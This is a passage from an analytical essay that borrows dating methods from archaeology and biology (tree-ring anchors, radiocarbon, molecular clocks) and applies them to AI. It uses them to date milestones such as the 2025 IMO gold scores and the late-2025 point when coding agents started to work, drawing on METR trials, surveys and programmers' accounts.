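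Clocks also depend on fossils, since biologists need some splits of known age to estimate the rate. Because of the dispute, Alexandre Zuntini and colleagues dated the same family tree twice in *Phylogenomics and the rise of the angiosperms* (2024), allowing flowering plants a maximum age of 154 million years in one version and 247 million in the other. A clock that depends so much on such limits can't independently check them.

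### A Viking settlement and a burst of cosmic rays

A dispute of this kind can end quickly if the evidence contains an *anchor*, a mark left by an event whose date is known exactly. Wood from the Norse settlement at L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland had such a mark.

Archaeologists already had 55 radiocarbon dates for the Norse occupation, but these ranged from before the Viking Age (793–1066) to after it. Laboratories measured many of them in the 1960s and 1970s, when radiocarbon dating was less precise, and some samples came from wood that was already old when the Norse used it. A Bayesian analysis in *New horizons at L’Anse aux Meadows* (Ledger, Girdland-Flink and Forbes, 2019) suggested that Norse activity might have lasted a century.

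Kuitems, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for European presence in the Americas in ad 1021*, used a burst of cosmic radiation to date wood. In 993 the burst raised the production of radioactive carbon by about 9 parts per thousand, compared with normal yearly changes of less than 2, and the jump appears in tree rings all over the world. Counting the rings from the jump to the outer edge of a piece of wood gives the year the tree was felled.

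The team measured three pieces of wood, each from a different tree. Each piece had its outer edge intact and cut marks from metal tools, which the local people did not make at the time. Matching the whole series of rings to the standard calibration curve dated each tree's felling to between 1019 and 1024. The team then compared the six rings most likely to contain the jump with a more detailed record. For all three trees, the best match dated the ring 29 places in from the edge to 992, so the trees were felled in 1021.

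All three pieces fitted 1021 best, but 1022 also passed the statistical test for each, so the exact year is slightly less certain than the title implies. An error of one year is still tiny compared with the earlier range of centuries. The Norse are unlikely to have cut wood that was already old because, as Kuitems and colleagues point out, three different trees would hardly have been dead for exactly the same time.

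Even so, 1021 is only the latest possible date for the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. The Norse may have come years earlier, and one exact year doesn't show how long they stayed. The team could not precisely date a fourth piece of wood, because it had only nine rings and none of them recorded the jump. Thera has no such anchor yet, because the rise in radioactive carbon that researchers found near 1528 BCE was too small and gradual.

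### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad as an anchor

The closest thing to an anchor in AI is a contest with new problems on a fixed date. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July. On each day, contestants had four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. The organisers kept the problems secret until the contest, so no model trained before it could have memorised the solutions.

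OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the score needed for a gold medal. OpenAI had hired three former medallists to grade the proofs, and it published them so that others could check. On 21 July Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, but the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded its work. Both models worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit, and neither solved the sixth problem.

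AI therefore first achieved a gold-medal score under these conditions no later than 16 July 2025. Google DeepMind's date is the better supported because the organisers confirmed that its proofs were correct. However, they said they could not verify how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28, one point below that year's gold threshold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. Google DeepMind therefore probably crossed the threshold between July 2024 and July 2025.

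A later test put the capability's arrival earlier than the contest date. Soon after the Olympiad, the website MathArena tried the problems on publicly available models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 13 points. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then had the same model repeatedly check and correct its own proofs, and reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that it solved five of the six problems. At first they suggested a method for two of the problems, but later runs omitted these hints.

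Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June. If Huang and Yang's grading is right, a public model with the right harness could have won gold four weeks before the contest. That would put the elicited date no later than 17 June, though the contest date remains the first reliable sighting.

One weakness of the Olympiad as an anchor, compared with the burst of 993, is that it tested only the models that someone chose to enter, whereas cosmic rays marked every living tree. A company whose model did badly could keep the result private. The difficulty of the problems and the score needed for a gold medal also change from year to year, so results from different contests aren't on the same scale.

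### What carries over to AI

Ward and Wilson's test can be applied to AI with little change, but few AI indicators come with the error estimates it needs. The test also assumes equal errors in both directions, while the errors reported for AI indicators are often lopsided, as with METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5. In such cases the test's result is a useful warning, but a value just above or below the limit means little.

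Bayesian models may work better for AI than for archaeology because much of the order of events is certain. Release dates are known to the day, and most commits are timestamped to the second. Timestamps can still be unreliable, as with the first commit by Copilot's agent, so a model of AI dates should include the chance that a date is an outlier.

Researchers can also rerun old AI models that are still available, as Huang and Yang did, but nobody can repeat the Norse voyage to test a theory about it.

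AI progress has no fixed rate like that of radioactive decay. Half of any sample's radioactive carbon decays in about 5,730 years, wherever the sample lies, so researchers need the calibration curve only to correct for changes in the air's radioactive carbon. By contrast, Ho and colleagues estimate that the speed of AI progress nearly doubled around April 2024.

A trend line through benchmark scores is therefore more like a molecular clock. Its rate differs between companies and kinds of task, just as a molecular clock's rate differs between lineages, and researchers have to fit it to models whose dates they already know.

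The flowering plant example also suggests how to interpret a gap between a benchmark and a record of use. If the benchmark trend dates an ability to March and the first commits that show it appear in July, the two dates don't conflict, because use normally comes after ability. Commits from January would conflict with the trend, and either the benchmark's threshold would be too strict for that work or the commits would not show the ability they seemed to show.

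The dating of the Thera eruption gives a good reason to publish raw results. Researchers could recalculate the eruption's date with each new calibration curve because laboratories had published the original radiocarbon ages. If an AI evaluator publishes only "passed in August", others can't correct that date if someone later finds faulty tasks or a poor harness. Publishing the scores and outputs of every run would let them do so.

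Calibration cannot, however, correct for the motives of the people reporting the evidence. Tree rings aren't produced to support a particular date, but an AI company can gain customers and investors from being first, and it decides which results to publish. The best protection is for companies to enter contests publicly before they see the problems, and for the organisers to grade every entry and publish all the results, including the failures.

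## When did AI coding agents start to work?

Many programmers say that coding agents began to work at the end of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, made the best-known version of this claim in a February 2026 post, where he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

Four months earlier, in October, Karpathy had dismissed AI agents with the words "they just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He was talking about agents in general, and he complained that they had no working memory and couldn't reliably use a computer. His February statement only partly reverses that view, because it was only about coding and he added that there were "a number of asterisks". An agent could easily meet the February threshold and still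 fail the October one.

Karpathy's description of his own work is more useful for dating the change. In November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions reversed. He wrote this down within about two months.

### November or December?

Other programmers put the change slightly earlier. On 4 January 2026 Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, wrote that "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November" felt like an inflection point. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, also dated the change to November in a newspaper article that Willison quotes. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the model releases of November and December the tipping point, according to LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026). The software engineer Martin Fowler also chose November,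 when, according to his *November Inflection* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025). Fowler probably copied the November date from Willison's January post, which he quotes. Willison had used GPT-5.2 for a project in December but remembered it a few weeks later as a November model. By 9 January LeadDev was quoting him with the right months. This small error suggests that such memories are accurate only to within about a month, and that two people who give the same wrong date may share a single source.

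People who date the change to November and those who date it to December hardly disagree. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, so someone who started using it a week later would naturally say December. Peter Steinberger, another programmer LeadDev quotes, thought the big step was from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, which was not publicly available before 11 December.

Few of these programmers seem to have noticed the change as it happened. The headline of Willison's post on the day Opus 4.5 came out was about how difficult it had become to evaluate new models. Six weeks later, he wrote about an inflection point. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes, wrote his last lines of code by hand "sometime in late 2025" without knowing they were his last.

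### Four thresholds

"Began to work" could mean at least four things:

1. **Long tasks.** An agent completes software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, half the time, on METR's tests.
2. **Delegation.** Skilled programmers leave more than half of their everyday coding to agents.
3. **Speed-up.** In a randomised trial, experienced developers work faster on their own projects with AI than without it, and the 95% confidence interval excludes no effect.
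4. **Visible use.** At least one in ten established public projects on GitHub shows traces of an agent.

The long-task threshold has the most precise date. In METR's January 2026 figures, OpenAI's o3 (released 16 April 2025) falls short of three hours and GPT-5 (released 7 August) passes, which puts the date between those two releases. It could be later, because METR's March correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would put GPT-5 at 171 minutes, just under the threshold. Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, would still pass comfortably, so the capability had very probably arrived by then.

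With a four-hour threshold, Opus 4.5 would be the first model in those figures to qualify, and the benchmark's date would match the programmers' accounts. With a two-hour threshold, o3 would qualify in April, exceeding it by one minute. Choosing the four-hour threshold after hearing those accounts would force the indicators to agree.

This date also applies only to METR's tidy, self-contained tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on AI's success at real work inside the companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer at the same success rate. These figures can't be compared directly with a 50% horizon, but they are a good reason not to assume that agents could do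 three hours of ordinary work in August 2025.

Visible use is also fairly easy to date. Robbes and colleagues found hardly any agent traces in 2024 but at least 15% of established projects had them by October 2025, so use probably passed 10% between March and October 2025. A stricter threshold gives a later date. METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at about 4% in early 2026.

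### METR's first developer trial

METR ran two randomised trials relevant to the speed-up threshold. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. They listed 246 real tasks, including bug fixes and new features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that most of them chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

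The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

This is strong evidence that AI had not yet met the speed-up threshold for these people and projects, though it may have done so elsewhere. The developers knew their code very well, which made them hard to outperform. The projects were also large and old, with conventions that the AI tools lacked information about.

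The trial also shows that programmers can misjudge their own speed by about 40 percentage points. That weakens much of the testimony about late 2025. It weakens Karpathy's less than most, because he said the main effect for him was that he could take on more projects, rather than finish the same ones sooner.

### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Fifty-seven developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

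Neither result meets the threshold, because both intervals include zero change. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 6% less time, with an interval from roughly 16% less to 5% more. The combined estimate therefore doesn't meet the threshold either.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

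Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on a third of a developer's tasks and none on the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving is about 13%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that suit AI from the study, only a fifth of the remaining tasks suit it, and the measured saving falls to 8%. The measured saving also falls if the developers who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse to join.

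Several other problems made the results hard to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers left some of their tasks without AI unfinished, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

The effect seems to have changed between the trials. Ward and Wilson's test for conflicting dates also works for two measurements of one effect. Applied to the logarithms of the task times, it gives *T* of about 5.1 for the first trial and the returning developers, above the limit of 3.84. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may have differed from the other six. They also chose new tasks, so the comparison does not isolate what changed over time.

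METR planned to redesign the study, perhaps with shorter experiments, higher pay or fixed tasks. It doesn't appear to have published another randomised trial since.

### What METR and others measured instead

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased the value of their work (METR, 2026). The median answer was a factor of 2 for March 2026 and 1.3 for March 2025. Developers in the first trial, which was under way in March 2025, were slower with AI but believed they were faster. Both results could be right, since the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of speed, but the trial is a good reason to doubt the survey's absolute figures.

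The growth between the two dates may be more reliable. If respondents exaggerate by the same proportion each time, their gain from AI still rose by about half during the year. However, they gave both answers in 2026, after hearing a lot about how much agents had improved. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

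METR also tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 (*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*, 2026). A language model estimated how long each successful task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR divided this by the time the person had spent. The resulting ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

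METR treats these figures as soft upper limits, because people use agents on tasks where they expect AI to help, and do some tasks only because they take little effort with AI. The person who saved the most time ran more than two main agents at once on average. Both trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed some of the benefit of running several agents at once.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 engineers who work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the last quarter of 2025, 1.0% of their working days produced code that would have taken an unaided engineer at least 24 hours. The share rose to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.2% in the second. The 90% intervals for the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 don't overlap, so the rise is probably real. It fits a change around December, but quarterly data are too coarse to show whether the change came in December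 or January. OpenAI's engineers may also have had new models before the public did.

Counting lines of code would date the speed-up threshold too early. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports a study by MIT and Wharton School researchers in which agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by only 20%.

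### The indicators and their shared sources

| Indicator | Date | Likely error | Likely bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour tasks at 50% success | April–August 2025 | Up to four months later | Too early for ordinary work, because the tests are tidy | METR |
| Karpathy's switch to agents | December 2025 | A few weeks | Too late, if older models would have served him | The Decoder |
| Other programmers' memories | November–December 2025 | About a month | Too late, because people noticed afterwards | Willison, LeadDev |
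| Slowdown in the first trial | After June 2025 | Unknown for other projects | Too late for smaller, newer projects | METR |
| Unclear result in the second trial | No firm date | Both intervals include no effect | Too late, because developers withheld tasks | METR |
| Self-reported value | March 2025–March 2026 | Up to a year | Too early, because people overestimate gains | METR |
| Output of Codex engineers | Late 2025–early 2026 | About three months | Too early for the public, if staff had unreleased models | Epoch AI |
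| Agent traces in public projects | March–October 2025 | Several months | Too late, because some use leaves no trace | Robbes and colleagues |

Five or six well-known programmers agree on late 2025, but their accounts are far from independent. They were all reacting to the same two releases, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) had called one of them the best model in the world for coding, so the programmers had reason to expect an improvement. They also read one another. Fowler quoted Willison, and Willison reposted Karpathy and Ford on a page he had labelled "november-2025-inflection". That page was unlikely to include people who noticed no change that month.

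METR may also have influenced the conversation. On 19 December, just before the Christmas break, it published its time horizon for Opus 4.5, then the longest it had measured (METR). Fowler and Willison both note that many people used the break to try the new models. So even if the capability had arrived in October, it might well have got the same reception in January.

For these reasons, the testimony should count as one indicator. Of these accounts, Karpathy's deserves the most weight because he described a change in what he did, not just an impression. The Codex engineers' output is partly independent because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but it could still depend on the same releases.

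### A jump, a threshold or a holiday?

The new models don't stand out from the trend on the general scale, as they should if they were a real jump in ability. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* now gives that model an ECI of 152, four points above Anthropic's previous model and one below the model Google had released six days earlier. Epoch updates the index, so this score differs slightly from older figures. METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November, and judged it an on-trend improvement.

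Opus 4.5 looks better on long software tasks. On METR's old task set, its time horizon was estimated at 289 minutes, against 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That difference is about three months of progress if horizons double every four months. But the uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so METR's tests can't show whether there was a jump of a few months.

Estimates of when progress sped up don't point to that winter either. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) dates the faster growth in time horizons to 2024. According to The Indian Express, the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic began in October 2025, which is closer to the disputed date. But two months at 1.9 times the old pace add less than two months of extra progress.

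Steady progress could still have felt sudden if it took agents past the point where delegating to them saved programmers time. If a task takes a programmer four hours to do, or two hours to check when an agent does it, delegating saves time only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. On METR's curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed at such a task about 26% of the time in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 about 53% in November. This programmer would have had good reason to switch at about the time Karpathy did. One who needed only 80 minutes to check the work would have had reason to switch some months earlier.

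Willison similarly wrote that models sometimes get "incrementally better" in a way that crosses an invisible line. Karpathy's warning to watch the agents "like a hawk" is also consistent with this, since someone who checks all of their work can tolerate many failures.

This explanation works less well for people who need dependable results. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* in The Decoder. If steady progress changed these people's minds that winter, the progress must have been in something METR didn't measure, such as how well an agent responds to correction. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus similarly objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't measure reliability.

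Marcus also thinks that much of the recent improvement came from harnesses and other tools around the models. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the same argument about 2025 and suggests that METR missed the change because it didn't test models inside Claude Code and Codex.

But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) had compared these harnesses with METR's own simpler ones by repeatedly resampling the results. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. The post's author admitted having missed this and found the result surprising.

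METR's result doesn't entirely rule out the harness explanation. Its agents worked alone, whereas Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who step in and give directions. A harness could make that collaboration much easier without lengthening the tasks an agent can do by itself. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told LeadDev that tools had improved and people had learned to use the models better. Still, Claude Code had been available since February 2025, so its release alone can't explain a change nine months later.

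The Christmas break probably explains why so many people noticed at once, but not why they kept using coding agents. Among public projects with labelled AI commits, the AI share continued to rise until at least March 2026, and the Codex engineers' output was higher again in the second quarter. If free time had been the main cause, use should have fallen when people went back to work.

The most likely explanation is that steady progress took agents past the break-even point for many skilled programmers, and two releases and a holiday then led many of them to switch within the same few weeks. It is also quite possible that agents improved modestly but suddenly at some skill that helps with long sessions. Karpathy mentions coherence and tenacity, but nobody has monthly data on either.

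### A date for each threshold

| Threshold | Date range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour tasks, half the time, on METR's tests | April–November 2025 | By 7 August 2025 |
| Some skilled programmers delegate most of their coding | Mid-2025 to December 2025 | 24 November–31 December 2025 |
| Measured speed-up for experienced developers | Not yet shown | None |
| Agent traces in a tenth of established projects | March–October 2025 | Mid-2025 |

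The end of the range for delegation is firm if Karpathy accurately described how he worked in December. The start is a judgement, because someone less famous may have delegated most of their coding months earlier without writing about it, and GPT-5 might have been good enough for a programmer who had learned to use it well. The date also applies only to early adopters. Karpathy guessed that a double-digit percentage of engineers were making a similar change, but nobody has measured when most programmers did.

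We can't tell from the evidence when AI began to speed developers up. METR's first trial makes it unlikely that AI was speeding up experienced developers on large, familiar projects before June 2025, and METR believes it probably was by late 2025. That belief is reasonable, but it is based partly on interviews with people whose colleagues had misjudged their own speed a few months earlier.
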